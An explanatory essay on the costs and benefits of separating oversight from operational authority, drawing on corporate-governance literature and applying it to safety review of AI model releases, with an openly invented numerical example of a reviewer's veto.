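# Costs and benefits of separating oversight from operational authority in organisations

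## What it means to split oversight from operation

Separating oversight from operational authority means having one person or body propose and carry out decisions, and another approve them and check the results. When a company releases a new AI model, for example, one executive can propose the release, approve it, carry it out and check afterwards how it went. If the company separates the two roles, that executive still proposes and carries out the release, but another person or body approves it and checks how it went.

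Companies choose whether to separate oversight from operation when they decide whether the chief executive may also chair the board. Banks make the same choice when they decide whether the officer who found a borrower may also approve the loan. In an AI company, the choice is whether to separate product authority, the power to build, schedule and release models, from safety authority, the power to require safeguards or stop work because of risk. Separation is attractive because people tend to judge their own proposals leniently. Its disadvantages include delay, lost information and the overseer's own failings.

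Suppose the head of product at such a company wants to release a model in March. If she also makes the final decision on whether its safeguards suffice, and later writes the review of how the release went, nobody else has judged it at any stage. That may be fine, because she probably knows the model better than anyone who might check her work, but she may also have a bonus that depends on releasing it in March.

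### The four steps of a decision

The usual vocabulary for this comes from two financial economists. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided a decision into four steps:

- Initiation is the making of proposals for using resources and drawing up contracts. The product team proposes a March release to paying customers.
- Ratification is the choice of which proposals go ahead. Someone says yes or no to March.
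- Implementation is the execution of what the ratifier has approved. Engineers put the model on the servers and open access.
- Monitoring is the measurement of how the decision makers performed, together with the handing out of rewards. Someone compares the model's behaviour and sales with what the proposal promised, and sets the product head's bonus accordingly.

Monitoring in this sense means more than watching. An office that watches closely but has no influence on anyone's pay, promotion or dismissal does only part of it.

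Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation together "decision management", because the people who propose something usually also carry it out. They call ratification and monitoring "decision control". In plainer terms, these are the operational role and the oversight role.

Under their test, oversight and operation are separate when no single person holds exclusive rights of both kinds over the same decision. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) defines a decision right as the right to decide on an action and to take it. The test applies to each decision separately, so it does not require two classes of employee. A head of product, for example, can approve her engineers' plans and submit her own release plan for approval.

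### Who bears the result, and who knows enough to judge

Fama and Jensen explain the division of roles by who bears the financial risk. Most people who deal with a company have a contract that limits their risk. Lenders get interest, employees a salary and landlords rent. The profit or loss that remains after those payments goes to what Fama and Jensen call residual claimants, who in a listed company are the shareholders. A chief executive who owns a small fraction of the shares can commit the company to an enormous project and will bear only a small part of the loss if it fails. This creates agency cost, which is the loss when someone who decides for others follows their own interest, plus the cost of preventing it.

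Someone who misuses a machine they own normally bears the loss, because its resale value falls. But a company cannot give each employee the right to sell what they work with and keep the proceeds, because, as Jensen and Meckling point out, that would turn them all into independent firms. Instead, it has to use rules about who may decide what, measures of performance, and rewards and punishments. Oversight is a large part of this substitute for ownership.

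The other thing that matters is what the overseer can know. Specific knowledge is detailed knowledge that costs a lot to pass from one person to another. General knowledge, such as a price or a quantity, travels cheaply. Jensen and Meckling treat these as the two ends of a scale, and they count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it. (Buying a physics textbook does not transfer the physics.)

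They also point out that it is easy to misjudge an overseer after a failure. In hindsight, the critical fact often looks easy to have passed on, since it was one quirk of one machine or one customer. But nobody knew beforehand which fact would be critical, so passing it on would have meant passing on all the detail around it, most of which nobody would ever use. The relevant effort is that of passing on all this detail. An engineer who has spent months with a model may know a hundred oddities in its behaviour, and an overseer would have to learn many of them to catch the one that matters.

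Fama and Jensen hypothesise that organisations will give oversight to other people when those who run operations do not bear the main financial results of their decisions. They also hypothesise that when the same few people hold both roles, those people will own most of the organisation.

The reasoning behind both is evolutionary. The organisations that survive are the ones that deliver what customers want at the lowest price while covering their costs, so they must have found some way to keep agency costs down. For evidence, Fama and Jensen look at listed companies, large law and accounting partnerships, mutual funds and savings banks, charities, universities and churches. Nearly everywhere that the decision makers do not bear the financial results of their decisions, they find some kind of board at the top, with power to hire, fire and pay the senior managers and to ratify and monitor important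 decisions.

Fama and Jensen describe a pattern but do not estimate how much any organisation gains by separating the roles. They also write that an effective system of control implies separation "almost by definition", which makes the hypothesis rather hard to refute. When a chief executive appears to dominate a company, they expect that he is more often good at working with its controls than at suppressing them. As evidence, they cite press reports of boards removing such executives, but they do not count the cases in which the board did nothing.

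Another limit of the theory is that it concerns only people who have put money into an organisation. Jensen and Meckling give pollution as an example of a harm that the decision maker does not fully bear. Some harms from a released AI model would be similar, because they would fall on strangers with no claim on the company. Investors have reason to appoint an overseer to protect those strangers only to the extent that harming them would lose the company money, through legal liability or lost business.

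### Why a small firm can combine the roles

In a three-person software firm whose founder wrote the code, knows every customer and owns the business, an outside overseer would need to learn most of what the founder knows before she could judge his proposals. Even then, she would have little to protect, because the founder bears the losses from his own mistakes. Fama and Jensen call such an organisation noncomplex, meaning that one or a few people hold the specific knowledge relevant to its decisions. It is efficient for those people to keep operation, oversight and ownership. Relatives and close business associates can hold minority stakes, since their long dealings with the founder give them other ways to monitor him.

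A firm run by its owners must choose its decision makers partly for their wealth and willingness to bear risk, not for skill alone. Owners with most of their money in one business cannot spread their risk, so they tend to turn down worthwhile but risky projects. Fama and Jensen think these drawbacks are tolerable in small firms, because there is little total risk to share.

Size is only a rough guide to complexity, however. A small research university may be complex because its professors and administrators each know things the others cannot easily learn, while a mutual fund with enormous assets may be noncomplex.

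Knowledge alone does not determine whether oversight should be separated from operation. In a small non-profit performing-arts group, the artistic director picks the performers, judges their work and takes the major decisions, and it would be efficient to leave everything to the director if agency problems did not exist. A board still chooses and evaluates the director because the money comes from donors. Fama and Jensen likewise expect a start-up that takes venture capital to adopt mechanisms that separate the two roles for important decisions, because some of the money at risk then belongs to outsiders, even though the founder's knowledge has not changed.

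### Five strengths of oversight

The word "oversight" covers powers of very different force. A safety team at an AI company could hold any of these five, or several at once:

| Power | What the overseer may do | At the release of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Give an opinion that the decider may ignore | The safety team recommends waiting a month |
| Right to be informed | See plans and results without asking a favour | The team receives every test result before the release date |
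| Escalation | Take a disagreement to a higher body | The team takes its objection past the product head to the board |
| Veto | Stop the decision | Nothing goes out without the team's signature |
| Later audit | Examine what happened and report on it | After three months the team checks whether the safeguards worked as promised |

Fama and Jensen's definition of oversight includes only the veto, which falls under ratification, and the audit, which falls under monitoring. Giving advice or information does not count, because it does not change who approves decisions. They apply this strictly to the Roman Catholic Church. Its parish councils are "only advisory", so they class the Church as the one donor-financed organisation they know of that lacks a board of donors with effective control. (They think vows of chastity and obedience, and training that is of little use outside the Church, partly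 make up for this.) By the same test, a company whose safety team may only advise has not separated oversight from operation, because the product head is better advised but still holds both roles.

The value of escalating a complaint depends on whether the body that finally hears it can say no, has time to listen, and does not owe its position to the person complained about.

A veto depends heavily on the right to be informed. The OECD, whose principles of corporate governance serve as an international standard, observes that board members from outside the company typically lack the access to information that its managers have. It suggests giving outside members access to people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk management, and to outside advice at the company's expense. Fama and Jensen expect boards to solve part of the problem by listening to each senior manager about the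 others. For that to work, the managers need protection from one another, so Fama and Jensen also expect that only the board can, in effect, dismiss a senior manager who sits on it.

Vetoes also differ in what happens when the overseer does nothing. If a release needs the overseer's signature, it waits while the overseer is ill, overworked or undecided. If the overseer instead has ten days to object, the release goes ahead when that period ends without an objection.

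A later audit can improve future decisions but cannot undo the one it examines. It influences them through pay, dismissal and reputation, and because a product head who expects an auditor to compare her promises with the results will promise more carefully. This works reasonably well for decisions that a company repeats often and can reverse, but poorly when the first mistake can do serious damage.

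### Degrees and levels

Fama and Jensen write only that oversight will be separate from operation "to some extent". That extent can vary in several ways at once: which of the five powers the overseer holds, how many decisions those powers cover, and how far up or down the organisation the division runs.

Much of the separation between oversight and operation happens well below the board. In an ordinary hierarchy, each level ratifies and monitors the proposals of the level beneath it. Auditors recommend that a clerk who sends out bills should not also receive or record customers' payments, since the clerk could otherwise pocket a payment and falsify the record. In a large accounting partnership, the team on a single audit handles both oversight and operation, and the partners' shared ownership and liability keep the team honest. A committee of managing partners makes higher-level decisions,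 such as where to open an office and whom to admit as a partner.

An AI company can separate oversight from operation at many levels. A second engineer can review the first one's code, a research director can approve the budget for training a model, and the board can approve the release. A company may separate the roles carefully at lower levels but not at all at the top, or it may have an impressive board above teams that review their own work.

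Jensen and Meckling model where in a company a decision right should sit. Let *d* be the number of levels between the chief executive's office and the person who holds the right. The cost of poor information, *I*(*d*), falls at first as the right moves down towards people who know more. The cost of conflicting aims, *A*(*d*), rises at a growing rate. The best level is the one that minimises *I*(*d*) + *A*(*d*), where moving the right one more step down would save as much on information as it lost through self-interest. Even at that level, some decisions are bad because the person making them lacks information, and others because that person puts their own interests first.

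The same reasoning applies to rights of oversight. Specific knowledge exists at every level of an organisation. The machine operator knows the machine, and the finance chief knows how the company should borrow. If people at lower levels have the knowledge needed to judge a piece of work, some of the judging belongs there too.

### The offices at the top

A company's board of directors is the highest body in its management and answers to the shareholders, who usually keep a vote on its membership and on matters such as mergers. According to the OECD, the board guides strategy, monitors the managers, and selects and if necessary replaces the chief executive. It therefore helps shape the plans whose results it will judge, so even the board is not purely an overseer. Some countries divide it into a management board of executives and, above that, a supervisory board with no executives, while others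 have a single board of executives and outsiders.

The chief executive runs the company's operations. A chief risk officer monitors the company's risks and whether they stay within the board's limits, usually while decisions are still open. The officer's powers can range from giving advice to vetoing decisions. An internal auditor examines whether the company's controls and risk management work. The OECD considers it good practice for internal auditors to report to an independent audit committee of the board. Such committees monitor and advise, but the whole board normally remains responsible for decisions.

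Job titles reveal little about who has the authority to stop an activity. Jensen and Meckling note that job descriptions are often the best written record of who holds which decision rights. In European banking, keeping such a record is becoming a formal duty. The European Banking Authority's draft guidelines, published for consultation (EBA, 2025), spell out a requirement for a documented statement of role for every member of a bank's management body, senior manager and holder of a key function.

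The chair leads the board and, under the 2018 British code as summarised in IAS Plus' *UK Corporate Governance Code*, is responsible for its overall effectiveness. Under the same code, the company should clearly divide the chair's responsibilities from the chief executive's. A company has split leadership if two people hold these posts and combined leadership if one person holds both. Under combined leadership, the chief executive leads the board that must judge his or her performance. The OECD regards split leadership as good practice for companies with a single board. Some countries accept, as an alternative, a lead director who is independent of the managers and has enough authority to take over when they have a conflict of interest. British listed companies may depart from their code, but they must disclose and explain any departure, according to the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code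 2024* guidance.

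## The costs and benefits that corporate finance names

In the early 1990s most large American companies had combined leadership, and investors and politicians were pressing them to give it up. Pension funds sponsored shareholder proposals for a split at Sears Roebuck and other large firms, a congressional subcommittee held hearings, and *Business Week* claimed that there was no cogent argument that a split would hurt a company's performance. Brickley, Coles and Jarrell (1997) dispute this in *Leadership structure*. They accept that a split brings a benefit, but they list costs that they think the reformers overlooked and conclude that theory alone cannot settle which arrangement is better.

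### What a separate chair is for

In Fama and Jensen's scheme, the board approves and monitors what managers do, so it seems odd for the top manager to lead the board. Jensen drew that conclusion in his 1993 presidential address to the American Finance Association, which Brickley and colleagues quote. He said the chair's job is to run board meetings and oversee the hiring, firing, evaluation and pay of the chief executive. He added, "Clearly the CEO cannot perform this function apart from his or her personal interest."

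An official of the Institute of Directors, a London trade group, said that a chief executive who also chairs the board is "marking his own exam papers". For example, a chief executive who has bought a rival company and is losing money on it can, as chair, influence whether the purchase comes up at the next board meeting, how much time it gets, and which directors sit on the committee that sets her bonus. She may do this in good faith, because she believes the purchase needs only another year.

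Jensen wanted an independent chair to have at least the rights to propose new directors and committee members and to set the agenda jointly with the chief executive. These rights affect what the other directors see and discuss. A company that appoints a separate chair but leaves the agenda and nominations to the chief executive gets very little of what Jensen recommended.

His argument identifies a conflict of interest without measuring the damage, which depends on how far the other directors already correct for it.

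### Who monitors the monitor?

Brickley and colleagues find it curious that participants in the debate had ignored the chair's incentives. A chair who can set the agenda and lead the dismissal of a chief executive has a great deal of power, and can use it for private ends. She might enjoy the company's hospitality but only skim the board papers. She might also resist every risky project, because she would gain nothing if it succeeded and be embarrassed if it failed. The resulting loss is the overseer's agency cost, the same kind of loss that a self-interested chief executive can cause.

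The economists Alchian and Demsetz had raised the general problem in 1972, and Brickley and colleagues asked, "who monitors the monitor?" One answer is for the chair to own a large part of the company, so that she bears the results of her own oversight, much as the founder of a small firm does. But in a large company, generally nobody on the board has more money and reputation at stake than the chief executive. Splitting the posts therefore tends to move power from the chief executive to someone with less to lose. Most of the few outside chairs in Brickley and colleagues' data owned substantial shares or had long ties to the firm, as one would expect if this cost were real.

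The argument shows that the cost exists, but not that it is as large as the one it replaces. A chair does not run the company's operations, so she has fewer opportunities than a chief executive to waste its money, and the other directors can replace her. Her fee is an extra expense, though a minor one for a big company. General Motors paid its outside chair, John Smale, $300,000 in 1993.

### What the chair has to learn

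Chief executives gain specialised knowledge by running the company. The chair needs much of it too, to decide what the board should discuss and whether to believe what the chief executive tells it. Having two people hold the posts therefore creates an information cost, because the chief executive has to pass this knowledge to the chair, which takes time and never fully succeeds.

The information lost by separating the roles may be a larger cost than it looks, because the chief executive chooses what to pass on and is most likely to leave out facts that would embarrass him. The cost may also be smaller than it looks, because combining the roles does not remove the problem. The other directors still have to judge the chief executive, and having him chair their meetings does not teach them any more about the company. A split therefore risks making the board's agenda less well informed, but the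 board's judgement of the chief executive was already poorly informed.

A company can reduce the cost by keeping the previous chief executive on as chair, since he already knows the company. Quigley and Hambrick (2012), in *When the Former CEO Stays on as Board Chair*, note that many outgoing chief executives do stay for a time. But Brickley and colleagues point out that he may get in the way of changes his successor wants to make. Many of the policies due for change will be his own.

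### Passing the baton

For the way companies hand over power at the top, Brickley and colleagues rely on Richard Vancil, a Harvard Business School professor who interviewed 28 chief executives about it and analysed the history of 227 large corporations between 1960 and 1984. Vancil (1988), in *How Companies Pick New CEOs*, an adaptation of his book *Passing the Baton*, compares the most common pattern to a relay race. With the details that Brickley and colleagues add, it runs like this:

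1. The chief executive, who also chairs the board, chooses an heir several years before he expects to step down, and makes the heir president or chief operating officer.
2. The heir becomes chief executive. The old chief executive remains as chair, so the company now has split leadership.
3. During a probationary period the board watches the new chief executive at work, and the old one passes on what he knows.
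4. If the new chief executive does well, he becomes chair too, and his predecessor leaves the board. If he does badly, the board can dismiss him fairly easily.
5. After a few years he gives the operating title to an heir of his own.

Merrill Lynch twice split the posts of chair and chief executive temporarily during a succession. In 1984 Roger Birk made William Schreyer chief executive and stayed on as chair for another year. When Birk retired, Schreyer took both posts and Daniel Tully became president. Tully became chief executive in 1992 and chair in June 1993, when Schreyer left the board.

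A rule that the chair must be an outsider would disrupt this process, and the resulting losses make up the succession cost. The new chief executive could no longer hope to become chair as a reward for doing well. The old one would lose a stage between full power and retirement, and might hold on to the job for longer. The board would lose a chair who knows from experience what the chief executive ought to be doing.

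Vancil's account of Dow Chemical suggests why the predecessor's presence can matter. Zoltan Merszei became chief executive in 1976, while his predecessor, Ben Branch, was still chair two years later. According to Earle Barnes, a senior executive who had competed with him for the job, Merszei ran the company by intimidation. Barnes took his worries to two board members, one a former chair and the other a former chief executive. The former chair arranged a private poll of the directors, and in April 1978 a majority voted that Merszei should step down. Roughly one in ten new chief executives lose their jobs this way, in Vancil's estimate, half of them within three years. He thinks outside directors find it extremely difficult to reach such a judgement without a former chief executive among them, and calls keeping one on the board "relatively cheap insurance". (The story does come from the winning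 side.)

But the relay is an awkward argument against splitting the posts, because companies that use it split them when the board knows least about its chief executive. The succession cost arises only if the split becomes permanent, and a company could replace some of the lost incentive with pay or shares.

The predecessor also has a conflict of interest in judging the new chief executive. By Vancil's own account, the sitting chief executive manages the search for a successor, so a predecessor who votes to dismiss that person admits his own mistake. An outsider can run the probation instead. After American Express removed James Robinson in 1993, an outside director became chair and a special board committee monitored the new chief executive, Harvey Golub. Five months later, the board dissolved the committee and made Golub chair.

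### Two people with a say in one decision

Brickley and colleagues report top managers' objections to a split, but note that managers "are hardly impartial". Managers argue that a separate chair would dilute the chief executive's power to lead, and that the two might become rivals. If both speak for the company in public, outsiders may be confused or may exploit any disagreement between them. Managers also argue that a split makes it harder to assign blame for poor results. These objections all concern the cost of sharing authority. Academics who defend combined leadership often appeal to "unity of command", the principle that effective management needs clear authority in one person. An article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance connects this principle with stewardship theory, whose adherents see less benefit in separation than agency theorists do.

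Brickley and colleagues also cite social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A standard problem in the field is that, whatever a group chooses, a majority may prefer something else. This can happen with only three directors and three options. For example, one director might rank a March launch first, a June launch second and cancelling third. Another ranks June first, cancelling second and March third. The last ranks cancelling first, March second and June third. They would then vote two to one for March over June, for June over cancelling, and for cancelling over March.

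This is a weak argument for combined leadership, because a board votes no matter who chairs it. It may even be an argument for separation. If these directors vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the order of voting decides the result. They end up cancelling if they start with March against June, but launching in March if they start with June against cancellation. A chief executive who controls the agenda could therefore get whichever result he wanted from the same directors.

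The case for a single leader is much older than corporate finance. In *The Federalist 70*, a newspaper essay of March 1788, Alexander Hamilton defended the American constitutional convention's decision to give executive power to one person. He wrote that a state could lose this unity by appointing two magistrates of equal rank, like the consuls of Rome, or by making a single magistrate obtain a council's consent. He expected much the same trouble from both.

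Rivalry often leads people to oppose a plan merely because they had no part in making it or dislike those who did. Consulting them can make this worse, because those who object then feel bound by pride to see the plan fail. Even without schemers, a council's differences of opinion would make the executive habitually weak and slow.

Hamilton especially stressed that shared power "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". A governor can claim that his council overruled him, while the council can claim that it was too divided to do better. New York's governor shared power with a council only in appointing officials. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nominations, and the public could not tell who was responsible. Hamilton also doubted that a small council made anyone safer, because its members could conspire, whereas people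 would watch a single leader closely.

How strongly Hamilton's argument counts against a separate chair depends on the chair's role. He was writing about the execution of decisions. In a legislature, he thought, speed was more often an evil than a benefit, and disagreement encouraged careful thought and restrained the majority. If the chair shares executive power, like a second consul, his argument applies in full. If the board is more like a legislature, which approves plans and holds the executive to account, his argument supports having one chief executive but gives hardly any reason to let that person chair the board. Fama and Jensen's division of roles puts the board much nearer to the legislature, although boards that also help to write strategy fall somewhere between.

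Hamilton was surprised that the Roman consuls did not quarrel more, and attributed this partly to their custom of dividing the work, with one governing Rome while the other commanded in the provinces. A chair and a chief executive may likewise reduce conflict by agreeing in writing which decisions each will make.

### The test, and the restraints that weaken the case for splitting

Brickley and colleagues combine all this in one condition. Let *B* be the fall in the chief executive's agency cost that a split would bring. Let *O* be the overseer's agency cost, *I* the information cost, *S* the succession cost and *H* the shared-authority cost, with the chair's fee included in *O*. Splitting makes shareholders better off only if

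*B* > *O* + *I* + *S* + *H*.

One large benefit can outweigh four small costs, so counting them does not show whether separation is worthwhile. Brickley and colleagues do not estimate the size of any of the five. They expect the balance to differ between companies, and they tentatively argue, from indirect evidence in company records, that the costs exceed the benefit for most large American firms.

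In the inequality, *B* is a reduction, so a split achieves less if other restraints already keep the chief executive in line. Brickley and colleagues observe that oversight and operation would be wholly combined only if the chief executive were the sole member of the board. Even when the chief executive also chairs the board, the board usually has separate committees for pay and auditing and keeps the right to dismiss the chief executive. In the years before 1997, the boards of Eastman Kodak, General Motors, IBM, American Express and Westinghouse removed people who held both posts. Critics replied that more independent boards would have acted sooner.

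Other restraints on managers are financial. A chief executive with a large shareholding loses money along with the other owners when the company does badly. Big investors can vote against the managers or lobby them. Managers also face the threat of a takeover, in which a buyer who thinks bad management has depressed the share price acquires the company and replaces them.

Vancil wanted boards to be more independent, and thought the best way to achieve this was a committee of all the outside directors. The committee would appraise the chief executive every year and take the lead in choosing new directors, which chief executives tended to do themselves. This would give a board several of the powers that Jensen wanted for an independent chair.

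Supporters of splitting can use the same devices, because share ownership can discipline a chair as well as a chief executive, and outside directors can appraise both. These devices therefore reduce *O* as well as *B*, and their effect on the balance depends on which they reduce more. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chairman and CEO* (2016), combined leadership fell from 77 per cent of S&P 500 companies to just over half in fifteen years, despite little research support for requiring a split.

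### The same terms in an AI company

The comparable choice in an AI company is whether the product head or a separate safety head decides if a model's safeguards are adequate. Every term in the inequality has a counterpart in this choice, but most of the counterparts differ from the original terms.

Separating oversight from operations can remove a conflict of interest. A product head who also oversees safety, and whose bonus depends on a March release, has the same conflict as a chief executive who judges her own performance. But a board chair leads the body that can dismiss the chief executive, while a safety head may be only the product head's equal, and both may report to the same chief executive. If the chief executive settles every dispute between them, one person again holds authority over both safety and product, one level higher. A board committee that can stop a release is closer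 to Jensen's independent chair than a safety department is.

An overseer's own incentives can create an **agency cost**. A safety head may refuse too often, because others will blame her for an accident but will not credit her with the revenue from a release. Or she may approve too often, because she works with the product team every day and wants to stay on good terms with them.

A company will find it hard to tell a careful safety head from a timid one, because nobody sees an accident that did not occur and the two can end up with identical records. If she delays a release from March to June and nothing goes wrong, she may have prevented a disaster or wasted three months. She has reason to be timid if the company judges her by accidents, and lenient if it judges her by delays. Shareholders have a similar difficulty judging a chair who blocks a bad acquisition, but they also have years of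 ordinary results to go by.

Giving the overseer a large shareholding also works less well here. It would give the safety head a reason to work hard to prevent losses to the company, but it would also give her the same financial interest in the March release as the product head. She would have no financial reason to worry about harm that the company will not have to pay for.

**The information cost.** A capable businessperson from another industry can learn to chair a board. Few people have the technical knowledge to judge whether an AI model's safeguards will hold, and many of those who do will be building models. The company can choose overseers from the product side, who may then be judging their friends' work, or hire outsiders and wait while they learn. A former product head is a less complete solution than a former chief executive who becomes chair in a relay succession, because what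 the product head knows about last year's model may not apply to this year's.

However, the cost may be lower than in the boardroom in one respect. Brickley and colleagues assume that the relevant knowledge arises on the operational side and must be passed to the overseer. A safety team that runs its own tests produces some of that knowledge itself, and may know more than the product team about how the model fails. To run those tests, the team needs access to the model and enough time before the release date, which is more demanding than receiving a report.

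Most of the **succession cost** disappears. A safety head is seldom a candidate for the product head's job, and the product head is not waiting to be given authority over safety as her last promotion, so taking that authority away from her does not disrupt succession. The remaining problem is career incentives. Ambitious people will avoid safety work if it leads nowhere, but if it often leads to a product job, the safety head has a reason to please her future colleagues.

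A company could borrow the idea of probation and let a new product head approve minor releases alone after several have gone well under a safety head's supervision. This is riskier than probation for a chief executive, because a good record with earlier models is weak evidence about a more capable later one.

Hamilton's list of the costs of shared authority applies here almost unchanged. The release has to wait for a signature. The product team resents objections from people who did not build the model, and a safety head who has publicly opposed a release may find it hard to change her mind. After an accident, the product head can point out that safety approved the release, and the safety head can reply that she never saw the important test result.

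His distinction between legislating and executing is useful too. A major release resembles a new law because there is usually time to deliberate and it may be hard to reverse. Once the model is in use and something goes wrong, speed matters more, and requiring two people to agree before anyone can switch it off would be dangerous. A company could require both signatures for a release but let either person order a halt. That would limit the harm from delay in an emergency but cause more unnecessary halts.

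Some of the restraints that made a split less necessary in ordinary companies are weaker when a company's risks fall on outsiders. Share ownership and takeovers discipline managers who reduce the company's value, but they do little about a manager who raises that value by exposing outsiders to a risk. A buyer looking for badly managed companies has no reason to target that company. A board committee can still help if its members have the authority and the will to consider people other than shareholders.

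### What a test of shareholder value omits

Brickley and colleagues ask whether a split is efficient for shareholders. That question is reasonable when shareholders bear most of the consequences, as they do when a chief executive overpays for an acquisition. It is less adequate when some of the effects are what economists call externalities, meaning that they fall on people outside the company.

Let *L* be the expected harm that separate safety authority would prevent, and let *s* be the fraction of that harm that would otherwise come back to the company as compensation, fines or lost customers. A shareholder test counts only *sL* as a benefit and omits (1 − *s*)*L*, the harm to outsiders that the company never pays for. If the law made the company pay for all the harm, *s* would be 1 and the test would omit nothing. But *s* falls when victims cannot trace the harm to its source, and when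 the damage exceeds what the company owns, because a bankrupt company cannot pay the remainder.

Jensen makes the same qualification in his later work. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, Jensen (2001) holds that society does best when every firm maximises its market value, provided there are no externalities and no monopoly. Because he was defending market value as a company's single goal, supporters of the shareholder test have to take this exception seriously.

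One response is to ask what shareholders want besides money. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, consider shareholders who care about other people, and companies whose harmful effects can't be fully separated from their production. A shareholder who dislikes the risk from a model may be unable to undo it by giving away her dividend, so she may prefer that the company release the model later and accept a lower profit. Hart and Zingales suggest that companies follow their investors' preferences, and that shareholder votes are one way to discover them. This brings the omitted benefit back into the calculation only to the extent that shareholders care about it.

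Another response is to leave externalities to the law, since a well-designed liability rule or regulation would raise *s*. In *Is Shareholder Profit Maximization Efficient?*, Goo (2026) argues that outside regulation cannot fully correct the problem while the law binds boards to put shareholders first, and he wants other affected groups to have seats on the board. If he is right, an overseer whom shareholders appoint and can dismiss will protect strangers less than those strangers would choose. But a board that answers to several groups may have a higher shared-authority cost, and it is harder to define what counts as a failure by the overseer.

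The shareholder test also omits some costs. If a delay keeps a useful model from people who would have gained far more from it than they paid, most of the loss falls on them, not the company. Counting outsiders therefore strengthens the case for separate safety authority only when the harm it spares them exceeds the benefits it delays or denies them. Profits and share prices don't measure either amount. Even if separation made no difference to a company's value, outsiders might have gained or lost a great deal from it.

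## What formal models add, with a worked example

Brickley and colleagues listed the costs of a split but did not work out what makes each one large or small in a given organisation. Economists have built small mathematical models that partly answer this question. The results hold only under the models' assumptions, but these are explicit, so a reader can check whether they fit a particular company.

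### Two approvals in a row

The simplest of these models leaves out self-interest and considers only people who make mistakes. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) ask how individual errors combine under different structures. In a hierarchy, a proposal goes ahead only if everyone in the chain approves it. In what they call a polyarchy, each evaluator can approve a proposal alone, so one evaluator may approve a proposal that another has rejected.

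Suppose two evaluators judge proposals independently, each approving 90 per cent of good ones and 20 per cent of bad ones. If both must approve, 81 per cent of good proposals and 4 per cent of bad ones get through. If one approval is enough, 99 per cent of good proposals and 36 per cent of bad ones get through. As long as both evaluators are fallible, requiring both approvals lets through fewer bad proposals but also fewer good ones, whatever the exact percentages. Which structure is better depends on how many proposals are bad and how serious each kind of mistake is.

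When a separate overseer has a veto, a release needs the product team's approval and then hers. She can stop a bad release that the team approved, but she can't rescue a good one that it has already dropped.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI company considers 100 releases, of which 10 are unsafe. Its product team passes 95 per cent of the safe ones and 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, so 85.5 safe and 3 unsafe releases would go out if nobody else checked them. (The fractions are averages.)

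The company now adds a separate reviewer with a veto. She passes 90 per cent of the safe releases that reach her and 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. She therefore stops 2.4 unsafe releases and 8.55 safe ones. Ignoring the cost of running the review, adding her is worthwhile if an unsafe release costs more than about 3.6 times (8.55 ÷ 2.4) as much as a wrongly stopped safe one.

Nearly four in five of her refusals are mistakes, even though she is quite a good judge, because only 3 of the 88.5 releases that reach her are unsafe. With so many safe releases, even a low false-alarm rate produces many mistaken refusals. The product team could conclude from this record that she is a nuisance, even though the company is right to keep her.

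The break-even ratio changes a good deal when one assumption changes:

| What changes | Unsafe releases she stops | Safe releases she stops | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | 8.55 | 3.6 |
| A poorly informed reviewer passes 60% of unsafe releases | 1.2 | 8.55 | 7.1 |
| An overcautious reviewer passes 60% of safe and 5% of unsafe releases | 2.85 | 34.2 | 12 |
| A careless product team passes 60% of unsafe releases | 4.8 | 8.55 | 1.8 |
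| Only 1 release in 100 is unsafe | 0.24 | 9.4 | 39 |

For the general formula, let *u* be the share of proposed releases that are unsafe. The product team passes a share *a* of the safe ones and *b* of the unsafe ones. Of those that reach the reviewer, she passes a share *p* of the safe ones and *q* of the unsafe ones. An unsafe release costs *D*, a wrongly stopped safe one costs *C*, and the review costs *K* per proposal to run. The split pays if

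*u* × *b* × (1 − *q*) × *D* > (1 − *u*) × *a* × (1 − *p*) × *C* + *K*.

Leaving out running costs, this becomes

*D* / *C* > [(1 − *u*) / *u*] × [*a* / *b*] × [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)].

Multiplying the first two brackets gives the odds that a release is safe once the product team has passed it, here 28.5 to 1. The last bracket is the reviewer's false-alarm rate divided by her catch rate.

This formula includes several of the costs that Brickley and colleagues described, but not the succession cost. An information cost raises *q*. The overseer's agency cost lowers *p* if she is timid and raises *q* if she is lenient. The product team's agency cost raises *b*, which makes the split more worthwhile.

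The overcautious reviewer's break-even ratio of 12 comes from comparing her with no reviewer. A company that could have either reviewer should compare the two directly. The overcautious one stops 0.45 more unsafe releases and 25.65 more safe ones than the moderate one, so she is the better choice only if an unsafe release is more than 57 times as bad as a wrongly stopped safe one. If the ratio is between 12 and 57, the company is better off with her than with no reviewer, but the moderate reviewer is the best choice of the three.

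### Delay

So far only refusals have cost anything. Suppose that each review takes a month, and that a month's delay to a safe release costs a tenth of what losing it altogether would cost. The reviewer passes 76.95 safe releases, all of them a month late, which costs as much as stopping another 7.7. The break-even ratio rises from 3.6 to about 6.8. (This ignores the 0.6 unsafe releases that also go out late.)

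In the formula, (1 − *p*) becomes (1 − *p* + *tp*), where *t* is the cost of the delay as a share of *C*. With these numbers, halving the review time would lower the ratio by the same amount as halving the wrong refusals, to about 5.2.

### Errors that go together

In the example, the reviewer passes 20 per cent of the unsafe releases that the product team has already wrongly approved. These are probably harder to judge than unsafe releases in general. If a company instead measured her pass rate on a random sample of unsafe releases and put that figure into the formula, the result would be right only if her errors were independent of the team's.

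Of the 10 unsafe releases, the team misses 3, and the reviewer would miss 2 if she judged all 10 alone. If both of her misses are among the team's 3, she stops only 1 unsafe release, and the break-even ratio rises to about 8.6. If both are among the 7 that the team catches, she stops all 3, and the ratio falls to about 2.9. If their errors are independent, the ratio lies between these two values.

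If *r* is the correlation between the two sets of misses and *q* is her pass rate when she judges alone, her pass rate for the unsafe releases that reach her is

*q* + *r* × √[*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) / *b*].

A correlation of 0.5 raises her pass rate from 20 to about 51 per cent, and the break-even ratio to about 5.8. (When her misses fall entirely within the team's, *r* is about 0.76. It can't reach 1, because the two miss different numbers.)

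Overlap in wrong refusals has the opposite effect. If she would refuse every safe release the team has already dropped, she wrongly stops 4.5 of the others instead of 8.55. A company that wants to know whether its reviewer is independent enough should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

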